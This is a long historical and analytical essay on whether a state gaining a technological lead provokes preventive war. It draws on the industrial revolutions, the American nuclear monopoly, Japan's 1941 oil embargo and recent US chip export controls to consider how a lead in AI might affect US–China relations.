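Nobody has set a threshold for a lead in a general-purpose technology. If we borrow the 80 percent rule for parity, Japan was far behind in computers per person, but the number of computers may not measure how well people used them. Victor Seow, a historian who also reviewed Ding's book, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption, since technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy in practice. The choice of indicators can also reverse how a case is coded. Ding found that China ranked around the world's top ten on innovation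 indicators but closer to fortieth on diffusion indicators.

Technologies also overlap, so one revolution can contain several candidates for the decisive technology, with different dates and leaders. Ding considers iron, the steam engine and the factory system in his thesis for the British case. The Foundation for American Innovation mentions interchangeable parts, electrification, industrial chemistry and the internal combustion engine for the American one. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts has estimated that steam contributed little to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its largest effect about a century after James Watt's engine. Anyone who treats steam as the decisive technology would have to place its main effect after Ding's British case ends.

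The benefits of a technology also spread to rivals. American industry profited from German chemistry, and American firms could put Japanese memory chips in their computers. The odds of war depend on the difference between the two states' gains. If a technology raised output by 30 percent in the leading country and by 20 percent in its rival, the leader's output would rise by only about 8 percent relative to the rival's. A technology can therefore transform both economies without changing the balance between them very much.

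The last decision is how much growth to attribute to the technology. Economists often start from an identity:

growth in output = (capital's share of income × growth in capital) + (labour's share × growth in labour) + growth in total factor productivity.

Total factor productivity is a residual, so it includes everything the other two terms miss, from better management to errors in the data. New technology also appears partly in the capital term, because a firm that buys electric motors is investing in capital. Researchers therefore cannot use the identity to work out how much of America's lead came from machine tools, or how much of Japan's stagnation came from a shortage of programmers. A historian has to make that judgement, and may already know the outcome when making it.

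### Three revolutions and the wars around them

With these reservations, the three revolutions can be coded for war as follows.

| Case | State with the advantage | Rival | War between them | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution, about 1780–1840 | Britain | France | Yes, 1793–1802 and 1803–15 | Much of the productivity gain came after the wars |
| Second industrial revolution, 1870–1914 | United States | Britain | No | Distance, limited demands and British concessions also favoured peace |
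| Computers, about 1960–2000 | United States in use, Japan in several export industries | Each other | No | The two were allies, and Japan did not overtake |

Britain's wars with France are the only possible case of a technological lead that led to a great-power war, and the case is weak. The French Revolution and France's conquests on the continent explain the wars much more directly, and Harvard's file codes France rather than Britain as the rising power. Commerce was part of the struggle, since Napoleon later tried to shut British goods out of Europe. But there is little sign that either government went to war in 1793 because it expected mechanisation to change the balance of power.

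The American case adds little to the comparison of Britain's two rivals, because a technological explanation for the shift in power does not explain why Britain and the United States stayed at peace.

Japan is the more interesting negative case, because influential Americans did fear that it would overtake them. Harvard's table omits this episode, although it fits the pattern of a false alarm that ended peacefully. The fear led to trade disputes and a 1986 agreement on semiconductors, but nobody seriously proposed war. Japan relied on American protection and had American troops on its soil. China does not depend on another country for its defence, so it is hard to generalise from Japan's case.

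If each revolution counts as one case, there is one war in three cases, and the 95 percent Wilson interval for the rate of war is about 6 to 79 percent. If the British case is coded as peaceful because its productivity gains came later, there are no wars in three cases, and the interval is 0 to 56 percent.

One could also count pairs of states. Britain fought the Netherlands from 1780 to 1784, so including that pair makes two wars in four pairs. The abstract of Ding's thesis describes Germany as well as the United States overtaking Britain, and adding the Anglo-German pair makes three in five. The share therefore ranges from zero to 60 percent depending on how the cases are counted, so none of these figures is usable as a rate.

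### Identifying the next one

Several of the reviewers' criticisms of Ding concern whether his theory can inform a study of war. Drezner's main complaint is that the theory works only in hindsight. Knowing that general-purpose technologies matter is of little use if nobody can tell in advance which technologies they will be. Ding accepts that forecasting them is difficult. People first valued electricity for its light, for example, but it raised productivity most later, in factories.

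He replies that there are early signs. One method uses patents to count how many fields cite a technology or use its vocabulary. Another measures the range of industries that advertise for people with the relevant skills. He says AI looks more general than biotechnology or blockchain on both measures. These methods can show that a technology is spreading into many fields, but not how much it will eventually raise productivity.

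Drezner also objects that the theory leaves out politics and describes transitions that begin decades before anyone sees them. He concludes that even an excellent strategy could fail if another country adopts the technology faster. Ding answers that his job was to explain how technology affects the rise and fall of great powers, and that policymakers can at least avoid mistakes such as turning away foreign students who would become engineers.

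Drezner's point is more reassuring when applied to preventive war. An advantage in diffusion is spread across thousands of firms and schools, so a declining state would have no obvious target for a limited strike and might not recognise its decline in time. A lead that depended on a few laboratories or factories would be easier to notice and to attack.

But leaders' beliefs may matter more here than which theory is correct. Ding thinks both governments have learned the wrong lessons from earlier industrial revolutions and are preoccupied with being first to the next breakthrough. If so, they may expect a sudden shift in power where he would predict a slow one, and that expectation, even if mistaken, is enough to create a motive for attack.

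Wei and Solingen ask whether war or geopolitical ambition might drive diffusion, rather than the reverse. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that military spending helped to develop some general-purpose technologies, but note that steam engines and electricity had commercial origins. If rivalry speeds up adoption, even a strong correlation between technological leadership and war would be hard to interpret. Wei and Solingen also worry that Ding identifies good training institutions by their results. He concedes that he has not specified which configurations work.

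The category of general-purpose technologies is itself open to doubt. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity and the internet, but also the factory system, which is a way of organising work, and chemical engineering, which is a field of study. A category this broad leaves the number of cases to individual judgement.

Some sceptics argue that electrification and computerisation had little in common. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends the parallel David drew between the dynamo and the computer. If the sceptics are right, the forty or fifty years electricity needed are no guide to AI.

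### AI that speeds its own diffusion

The most important reason to doubt that AI will follow the historical pattern is that it might drive its own diffusion. Wei and Solingen only ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that its own replication spreads it.

The argument is especially strong against Ding's theory, in which the scarce resource is people who can adapt a technology to each use. Unlike a dynamo, which could not redesign a factory, an AI system that writes software and plans engineering work can do some of the adapting, and copies of it can work in many firms at once. A country with few engineers could then catch up by using AI to do their work. Broad training would become less important, and access to the best models and the chips that run them would become more important. A lead at the frontier could therefore matter much more than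 it did in any of Ding's three cases.

A shortage of engineers was only one source of delay. Factory owners also had to replace buildings and machines, and they had little reason to hurry while the old ones still worked. Armed forces adopting AI would likewise have to test systems, train people to use them and buy compatible equipment. If scarce skills caused half of a forty-year delay, AI that removed the shortage would still leave a delay of twenty years.

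In the bargaining model, halving the delay would not be enough to give the declining state a reason to attack. It would gain from even a costless war only if the rising state's chance of victory climbed steadily from 0.4 to 0.7 in less than about seven years. If war cost each state one year's stake, that chance would have to jump by more than 25 percentage points in a single year. Changes that fast seem unlikely when they require building factories or retraining an army. They are easier to imagine in cyber operations, where a new capability may need little more than software and the computers to run it.

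## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The atomic bomb changed the military balance much faster than electricity or computers did. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August, and no other state had one until August 1949. The United States was already the world's richest state, so the bomb widened the ruling power's lead instead of helping a challenger. The monopoly is therefore the closest precedent for the scenario that worries Patell and Guest, in which the leading state suddenly pulls further ahead.

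The atomic bomb's military effect was less sudden than its invention. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online essay that treats the bomb as the standard example of abrupt technological change, roughly estimates that an atomic bomb at first cost about as much to make as conventional explosives with the same energy. Atomic bombing became about ten times cheaper than firebombing only around 1950, when the United States had more than 100 bombs.

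### A small arsenal and a large army

Avey, in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, gives these figures for the American arsenal.

| Year | Warheads | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Even these few bombs were hard to use. From 1946 until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 American bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble a single weapon, and all the crews together could prepare two a day. At that rate, preparing the 50 bombs of 1948 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target.

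The Soviet army had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within 30 days of mobilising. In March 1949, the British estimated that Western forces could muster about ten divisions against a Soviet attack. American intelligence rated a Soviet rifle division at half the combat power of an American infantry division, and some estimates exaggerated what the Soviet army could do. Avey thinks these errors were too small to change the conclusion that the West could not defend Europe with conventional forces.

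American war plans therefore began with a retreat from most of continental Europe. Bombers would then attack Soviet industry with atomic weapons while the United States raised an army to retake the lost territory. A committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that even atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

### How the monopoly ended

Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima and put his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge. Soviet intelligence already had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, and Soviet scientists copied the design for their first test. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved them a year or two. They still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, and they had a weaker industrial base than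 the United States, whose project had needed 130,000 workers.

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied widely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime American project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw the project for the government, had warned in 1944 that a capable rival could catch up in three or four years. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris a few days later, and President Truman announced the test in September.

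A government that expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 would have thought it had four more years to decide whether to start a preventive war. The United States still kept a large lead after the Soviet test. By June 1950, it had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, while the Soviet Union could reach American territory only with one-way bomber flights or bombs smuggled in by ship.

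### Why the Soviet Union did not attack

Stalin also had a motive for preventive war. In 1946 the United States had nine bombs and his army could probably have overrun much of western Europe, but the American arsenal was growing every year. He chose to build his own bomb and mostly avoid confrontation. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed date but left in May 1946, and later that year the Soviet government dropped its demand for control of the Turkish Straits.

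The Berlin blockade of June 1948 is harder to explain, because the Soviet Union could have waited a year for its own bomb before cutting the land routes to the western sectors of the city. Avey argues that Soviet leaders felt forced to act because their position in Germany was worsening, and that fear of a nuclear war made them keep the risks low. They made few preparations for a wider war and accepted defeat when the Western airlift succeeded.

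Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed the American bomb in their decisions about Berlin. The Soviet Union had also just lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, which was reason enough for caution. But the episode counts against the idea that a sudden lead by the strongest state always provokes its rival to attack. The Soviet Union may have tolerated the lead partly because it expected to catch up.

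### The American case for preventive war

Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would stop any country that was not a firm ally from making atomic weapons, by destroying its plants if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then in opposition, called for a showdown before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

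The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread in American strategic thinking after 1945. Leaders often advocated it in cryptic terms because attacking first violated a powerful American ideal, so it is hard to know how many supported it. Gentile also uses "preventive war" for strikes on an enemy that appears to threaten an air attack, some of which Levy would call pre-emptive.

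The public argument intensified after the monopoly ended. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews proposed going to war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech. A week later the air force suspended Orvil Anderson, head of its Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week if ordered to.

Marc Trachtenberg's "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1989) shows that worry about a declining nuclear advantage influenced American strategy until about 1954, and that serious officials considered preventive war. In a 1953 memo, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. During the monopoly, however, even a convinced advocate of preventive war had reason to wait, because the American arsenal was still growing and more than tripled in 1949 alone.

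### Why the government rejected it

The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret strategy review that State and Defense Department officials completed in April 1950, gave the fullest official answer. It warned that the Soviet Union might be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack by 1954. It treated war as one of four options, alongside isolation, existing policy and a rapid build-up.

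The drafters reported two arguments from supporters of war. The first was that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and held back its army only out of expediency. The second was that democracies could not mobilise fully without the crisis of war. The drafters called this second argument powerful in the light of history.

They nevertheless rejected war, partly because they thought it would fail militarily. The United States could at first attack only with atomic weapons, and bombing would not make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet forces could still occupy most or all of Eurasia, and the long war that followed would destroy the free institutions of western Europe.

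The drafters also thought that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans. They expected many people abroad, especially in western Europe, to doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard for the United States to build a stable order even if it won. They thought these objections were strong enough to rule out an attack. The objections might not have held up if the United States had expected to win with few losses, but it never had that choice.

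NSC 68 rejected preventive war but accepted pre-emption, holding that the United States should strike first, if it could, once a Soviet attack was on its way.

The bargaining model gives a similar answer with plausible numbers. Suppose the Soviet Union's chance of winning was 0.3 in 1950 and would rise to 0.5. Even if the whole rise came in one year, a discount factor of 0.9 would make the left side of the inequality only (0.9 × 0.5) − 0.3 = 0.15. War would benefit the United States only if each side's losses from the fighting were less than about 0.8 units, or 8 percent of everything at stake. Losses would almost certainly be larger in a war that began with the loss of western Europe.

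A negotiated settlement looked no better to the drafters. An agreement to control atomic energy would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, which could then attack with its army. They assumed the Soviet government would break any agreement it could safely break. This is a commitment problem, but it did not lead to war because war was so unattractive.

NSC 68, the National Security Council paper, recommended a military build-up. It concedes that more American bombs would not by themselves change the situation much, but argues that stronger armies, air defences and civil defences could postpone the date when the Soviet government would consider a surprise attack worthwhile. The bargaining model does not include the option of delaying an attack through such a build-up.

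The United States could also afford it. By the paper's figures, American output in 1949 was $255 billion and Soviet output about $65 billion. The United States spent 6 percent of its output, about $15 billion, on the military, and the Soviet Union spent 14 percent, about $9 billion. The drafters believed that the Soviet Union got more fighting power for its money, but the United States had far more room to increase its spending.

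### China's programme in 1963 and 1964

The American government considered a preventive attack again when China approached its first nuclear test. This time the United States had thousands of warheads, while China was poor and had none. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President Kennedy was deeply concerned about a Chinese bomb and seriously considered force. Officials discussed attacking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants.

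William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed this debate from declassified documents. In July 1963, Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against China's programme, but Khrushchev showed little interest. At the State Department, Robert Johnson argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much and that an attack would do heavy political damage. President Johnson's senior advisers agreed in September 1964 that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

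Kennedy and the State Department's analyst assessed much the same programme but disagreed about how much it would matter. The size of an expected shift in power is a matter of judgement, and that judgement can change when a new president takes office.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes as a reference class

These debates suggest another way to estimate the risk of preventive war. Instead of studying pairs of states in which one overtook the other in power, researchers can study how often states attacked others that were about to acquire a dangerous technology. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) presents a dataset of every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons.

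In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in Norway that Germany needed for its nuclear programme, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime attacks, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

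Fuhrmann also describes attacks that states considered but did not carry out. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main facility in 1967. India's government approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant. The United States was prepared to risk war with North Korea in 1994.

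Excluding Iran, whose case was still open when he wrote, the cases in his essay form thirteen pairs of attacker and target. An attack occurred in six pairs, and a state only considered one in the other seven. The resulting attack rate of 46 percent probably overstates the share of considered attacks that states carried out, because attacks leave physical evidence, whereas a discussion that came to nothing is known only if someone recorded it and the record became public. If only peacetime attacks are counted, an attack occurred in two of nine pairs.

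An attack is also much smaller than a war. The Israeli raid of 1981 killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, far fewer than the 1,000 deaths a year that Harvard's team requires for a war. A researcher using that threshold would code both Israeli raids as peace. The dataset is therefore better evidence about limited strikes than about great-power war.

Such strikes also do not stop a programme for good. The two Israeli raids seem to have delayed their targets' programmes only modestly, and wartime attacks often missed or overlooked important sites. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, delaying a shift in power by three years is worth 27 percent as much as preventing it forever (1 − 0.9³), and a ten-year delay is worth 65 percent as much.

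Fuhrmann and Kreps find that states are more likely to attack or consider attacking if they have fought the target before, if it is highly autocratic, or if the two disagree about foreign policy. Other researchers have reproduced the estimate for past fighting from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the coding of cases. The pattern fits Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, as well as the debates about China, which had fought American troops in Korea.

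In their statistics, neither the risk of retaliation nor international condemnation seems to deter attacks, which is surprising given the American debates. Yet Fuhrmann attributes American restraint towards China and North Korea partly to the military consequences, and India's restraint partly to fear of condemnation. Both the statistics and these explanations could be right if such consequences matter greatly in a few cases but are too hard to measure for a pattern to appear across many.

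Recent events have changed the counts. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the media implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a direct war with it. Both countries attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, as the BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) recounts. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024, so the pattern of direct conflict preceding such attacks may still have held. Horschig compiled a rival dataset of preventive attacks between 1942 and 2023 in *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye* and found that they had become more frequent.

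### The size of the shift and uncertainty about it

Fuhrmann and Kreps explain attacks mainly by how threatening the target seems, while Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, focus on what the attacker can see. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government chooses to make, rather than from economic growth. A rival can therefore threaten war to stop the investment. If the rival can see everything the state does and its threat is credible, the state won't invest and there will be no war. The risk of war arises when a state can invest in secret and present its new weapon as a fait accompli, because a rival that knows this may attack without conclusive evidence.

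A simplified calculation shows how the size of the shift and the uncertainty combine. Suppose that a state thinks there is a probability q that its rival is secretly building a weapon. The finished weapon would cost the state S, and an attack that is sure to stop it would cost A. Attacking pays if

q × S > A, or equivalently q > A/S.

A suspicion of just over 25 percent is enough to make an attack worthwhile if the weapon would do four times as much harm as the attack. If the attack would do more harm than the weapon, it isn't worthwhile, however good the evidence.

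An easier or more effective attack is therefore also more likely to be a mistake, because the attacker will act on weaker evidence. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

In 1949, American officials were nearly certain that a Soviet programme existed but badly wrong about its progress. War would have been so damaging that a better forecast would probably not have changed the decision not to attack. In 1964, American officials knew a good deal about China's programme, and most did not think the bomb would shift power enough to justify an attack. Both decisions fit the theory, but almost any decision can be made to fit, because historians usually infer A and S from what governments decided.

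### Transition, reversal or neither

The monopoly contains two shifts in power that ran in opposite directions. The table applies the four questions from the opening section to each.

| Question | American lead, 1945–49 | Soviet recovery, 1949–54 |
|---|---|---|
| Which state gained? | United States, the ruling power | Soviet Union, the rising power |
| In what resource? | Atomic bombs and the means to deliver them | The same, added to a much larger army |
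| How much did the odds of winning a war change? | Modestly, since planners still expected a long war | Potentially a great deal, if a surprise attack became possible |
| How fast and how foreseeably? | From 2 bombs to 170 in four years, and Soviet spies knew of the programme before 1945 | The test came years before the most probable date, but officials expected the main danger in 1954 |

A researcher who follows the second column of answers can code the episode as part of a power transition, as Harvard's file does by listing the Soviet Union as a rising power that never fought the United States. The Soviet economy was recovering quickly, and Soviet scientists were closing the gap in weapons. But Soviet output was only about 25 percent of the American level in the National Security Council's figures, and somewhat more than a third in the estimates that Avey uses. One can call the two powers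 close only by treating the conventional military balance as roughly even, as Avey does.

The first column supports coding the monopoly as the reversal of a power transition. The Soviet Union ended the war as the strongest land power in Europe, and the bomb then shifted the balance back towards the United States. Organski's theory would predict less danger from this shift, while the preventive account would predict more.

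Coding the case as neither is also reasonable. The United States ranked first before the bomb, during the monopoly and after the Soviet test, so neither country overtook the other. A dataset like Houweling and Siccama's would list the pair as unequal and would not show that the United States had gained and then lost a nuclear monopoly.

The case ended without a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the significance of that outcome depends on which of the three codings is used. Peace is mild evidence against the danger of transitions under the first coding, supports Organski under the second, and only adds to the comparison group under the third. The end date also matters, because stopping in August 1949 leaves out the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones.

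### Counting, testing and using the bomb

Atomic bombs could be counted, and each required a known amount of scarce material. A government that learned how much plutonium its rival had produced could estimate how many bombs the rival had. This was harder in practice during the monopoly, since few people even in the American government knew the size of its arsenal. AI has no obvious unit to count. The number of chips a country has measures what it could train or run, but is a poor guide to how good its models are or what its armed forces do with them.

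Other states can also detect a nuclear test. The United States learned within days of the Soviet test that its monopoly was over. AI developers test their models too, but the results depend on the tasks they choose, and a rival cannot detect a breakthrough from an aircraft flying near the border. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, such uncertainty makes an attack based on weak evidence more likely.

Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do militarily, but how to gain anything from it was much less clear. *The Foundations of a New World Order* treats the United States as unusual among nuclear states because it was the first, and its officials had no established understanding of how such weapons could be used. The 1950 National Security Council paper described a country that could deliver a powerful atomic blow but was not prepared to threaten one to get its way in negotiations. A state with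 a sudden lead in AI would face the same difficulty, and would also have to find out which military tasks its systems could do.

A trained AI model would also be easier to copy than the bomb was. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union only a design, which took four years and a huge industrial effort to turn into a bomb. A spy who stole a trained model's files would have the working product, and the spy's government would need only suitable computers to run it.

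## Japan in 1941 and the comparison with chip export controls

The Soviet Union waited out the American nuclear monopoly, but Japan, which also faced a stronger rival that was pulling further ahead, attacked the United States in December 1941. American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's, and Japan had no way to threaten the American mainland. Some commentators now compare American limits on China's access to advanced chips with the oil embargo that preceded the attack. If they are right, controls meant to preserve a lead in AI could help start a war.

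### Two deadlines

According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States. The only other convenient supplier, the Dutch East Indies, produced 3 percent of the world's oil, compared with America's 63 percent. The United States opposed Japan's war in China and had been tightening sanctions for a year. It restricted aviation fuel in July 1940, scrap iron in September, steel in December and copper in January 1941.

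In July 1941 Japan occupied southern French Indochina, from which it could attack British Malaya and the Indies. President Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets, so Japan needed American permission to spend its dollars. He meant to keep some oil flowing and spoke of a "noose around Japan's neck" that he could jerk now and then. But officials led by Dean Acheson at the State Department refused every application, and Roosevelt let the resulting embargo stand when he learned of it in August. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, and Japan lost between half and three quarters of its foreign trade.

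Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half, as Morton recounts in *Japan's Decision for War*. In September the head of the government's planning board warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use.

Japan faced a second deadline at sea, where its relative position would have worsened even if the oil had kept flowing. In late 1941 its fleet had 70 percent of the tonnage of the entire American navy, and it was still ahead in the Pacific, with ten aircraft carriers to America's three. Japanese planners expected the tonnage ratio to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944, because Congress had ordered a huge expansion of the American fleet in July 1940.

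### From September to December

On 6 September an imperial conference agreed to continue negotiating but to prepare for war by the end of October. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from both Indochina and China. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe urged Army Minister Hideki Tojo to "give in for a time" over China. Tojo refused, Konoe resigned, and Tojo succeeded him on 18 October. A second conference on 5 November set a deadline for diplomacy, which the government later extended to 29 November. The fleet sailed for Hawaii on 26 November, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded. The government made the final decision for war on 1 December, and Japan attacked six days later.

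Few of these leaders expected to win a long war. They planned to seize Southeast Asia's oil and other resources, fortify the islands around it, and make the fighting so costly that the United States would negotiate.

A paper for the September conference argued that any concession would be followed by demands for "more and more concessions" as the American military grew stronger. This is the commitment problem as a declining power faces it. Harvard's file lists Japan as the rising power, which fits its expansion since 1931, but by 1941 Japan expected to lose ground to the United States.

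In the bargaining model, whether Japan fights depends on the American terms. Suppose the whole stake is worth 10 units, Japan's chance of victory is about to fall from 0.2 to 0.05, and each side would lose 1 unit by fighting. Fighting immediately is worth 1 unit to Japan (0.2 × 10 − 1). The United States could at most hand over the whole of the present period's stake, worth 1 unit. From the next period it could expect 8.5 units from fighting (0.95 × 10 − 1), so it could credibly leave Japan only 1.5 of the 10. With the discount factor still at 0.9, waiting would then be worth up to 2.35 units to Japan (1 + 0.9 × 1.5), more than fighting immediately. If the United States offered nothing, waiting would be worth nothing and Japan would fight.

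Japan's actual losses from the war were far greater, and by this arithmetic even submission is better than war once those losses exceed 2 units. Nagano argued that surrender would bring "spiritual as well as physical ruin". Japan's leaders treated giving in as a heavy loss in its own right, which a model that counts only territory and resources would leave out.

### Trade expectations

Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) explains the attack with a theory of trade expectations. Liberal theorists generally hold that trade discourages war because both sides would lose the trade if they fought. Many realists argue that dependence makes a state vulnerable and therefore more willing to fight for control of what it needs. Copeland argues that either view can be right, depending on whether leaders expect the trade to continue.

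One way to write this is to suppose that trade brings a dependent state a benefit B, that a cut-off would do it harm C, and that it puts the probability of continued trade at q. The expected value of relying on trade is then

q × B − (1 − q) × C,

which is positive only if q is greater than C/(B + C). If a cut-off would do five times as much harm as trade does good, the state needs to be more than 83 percent confident that trade will continue. A small loss of confidence can therefore make peace much less attractive, although whether the state fights also depends on what it expects from war.

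*When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland 2022) describes a dilemma for a rising state, which must look moderate enough for others to keep trading with it but strong enough to deter them from cutting it off. Japan's attempts to secure supplies in the 1930s made it look more aggressive, which gave Britain and the United States new grounds for restrictions.

Copeland reports support for the theory in almost 87 percent of his cases, which run from 1790 to 1991. In a roundtable on his book, Benjamin Fordham objects that the cases consist of crises, wars and the periods leading up to them (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues 2016). They leave out long stretches of peace, such as relations between Britain and the United States after the Venezuelan crisis, and so may lead Copeland to underestimate trade's contribution to peace. Harvard's list has a similar problem.

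Fordham also thinks Copeland neglects domestic politics. Assassinations and other pressures had helped put uncompromising men in charge of Japan, so records of their discussions in 1941 would not reveal how much domestic politics mattered. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that theories of this kind do not trace expectations about trade to objective features of the international system. Without such a link, a researcher can easily infer gloomy expectations from the fact that war followed.

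*Growth, Import Dependence and War* addresses why Japan, the follower, attacked in 1941, although the usual theory predicts that a leading state will attack a follower that is catching up. In the paper's model, dependence on strategic imports can lead a follower to strike first if its rival might blockade it.

### Did the embargo cause the war?

The order of events suggests that the embargo was not the original cause. More than three weeks before the asset freeze, the conference of 2 July approved the move into southern Indochina and declared that the risk of war with Britain and the United States would not deter Japan. Michael Barnhart, a historian interviewed in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, traces the army's plans to the First World War. Japanese officers concluded that Germany had lost because it depended on imports that the British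 navy could stop, and that Japan had to become self-sufficient by expanding its empire.

The embargo still seems to have changed Japan's decision. In July Japan was considering several options, including an attack on the Soviet Union. Once the oil stopped, each month of talks used up fuel that the navy would need if the talks failed. Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war, but says that the embargo pushed Japan into the logic of preventive war. The embargo explains the timing of the attack better than it explains Japan's imperial ambitions.

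Scholars also disagree about American intentions. Lehmann (2009) considers the embargo deliberate, the product of a policy dating back to the years after the First World War. Record says officials went beyond a more limited order. Most historians reject the further claim that Roosevelt was trying to provoke an attack, according to BloombergQuint's *Japan’s Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump’s Huawei Ban*. Barnhart says the prevailing view in the State Department was that Japan would never risk a war that would ruin its economy.

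### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the technology for making them. The restrictions were meant to undercut China's ability to make such chips itself, according to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. China complained to the World Trade Organization that December. By early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the specialised chipmaking equipment, had adopted controls of their own. In October 2023 the United States tightened its rules to cover chips that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had adapted to fall just within the original limits.

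President Trump partly reversed this policy in December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a powerful processor, though two generations behind Nvidia's best. Under a January 2026 rule, the government began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the rule's conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers. A 25 percent tariff also applied.

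Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. The first ones came in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each buyer's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

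By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which was limiting imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If all ten buyers that Washington had approved had received that many, the total would be 100,000, a sixth of the number in Hong Kong.

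These figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the H200's price. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

On 16 November the United States moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. Nvidia said the next day that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

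### Oil and chips compared

The investor Ray Dalio made the comparison most directly when he said that "chips is like oil back then" in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). Both are inputs that matter to military power and that a rival can withhold. American officials in 1940 also debated which grades of petrol to sell to Japan, much as officials now debate which chips to sell to China.

But oil was vital to Japan in a way that advanced chips are not yet vital to China. Without oil, Japan's ships and aircraft would have stopped. Chips already in data centres keep working after an embargo, so a cut-off only slows the growth of computing power. Older chips, which China makes itself, are enough for most weapons and factories. A closer precedent may be the American ban on scrap iron in September 1940, which prevented any significant expansion of Japanese steelmaking. Japan did not respond to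 that ban by going to war.

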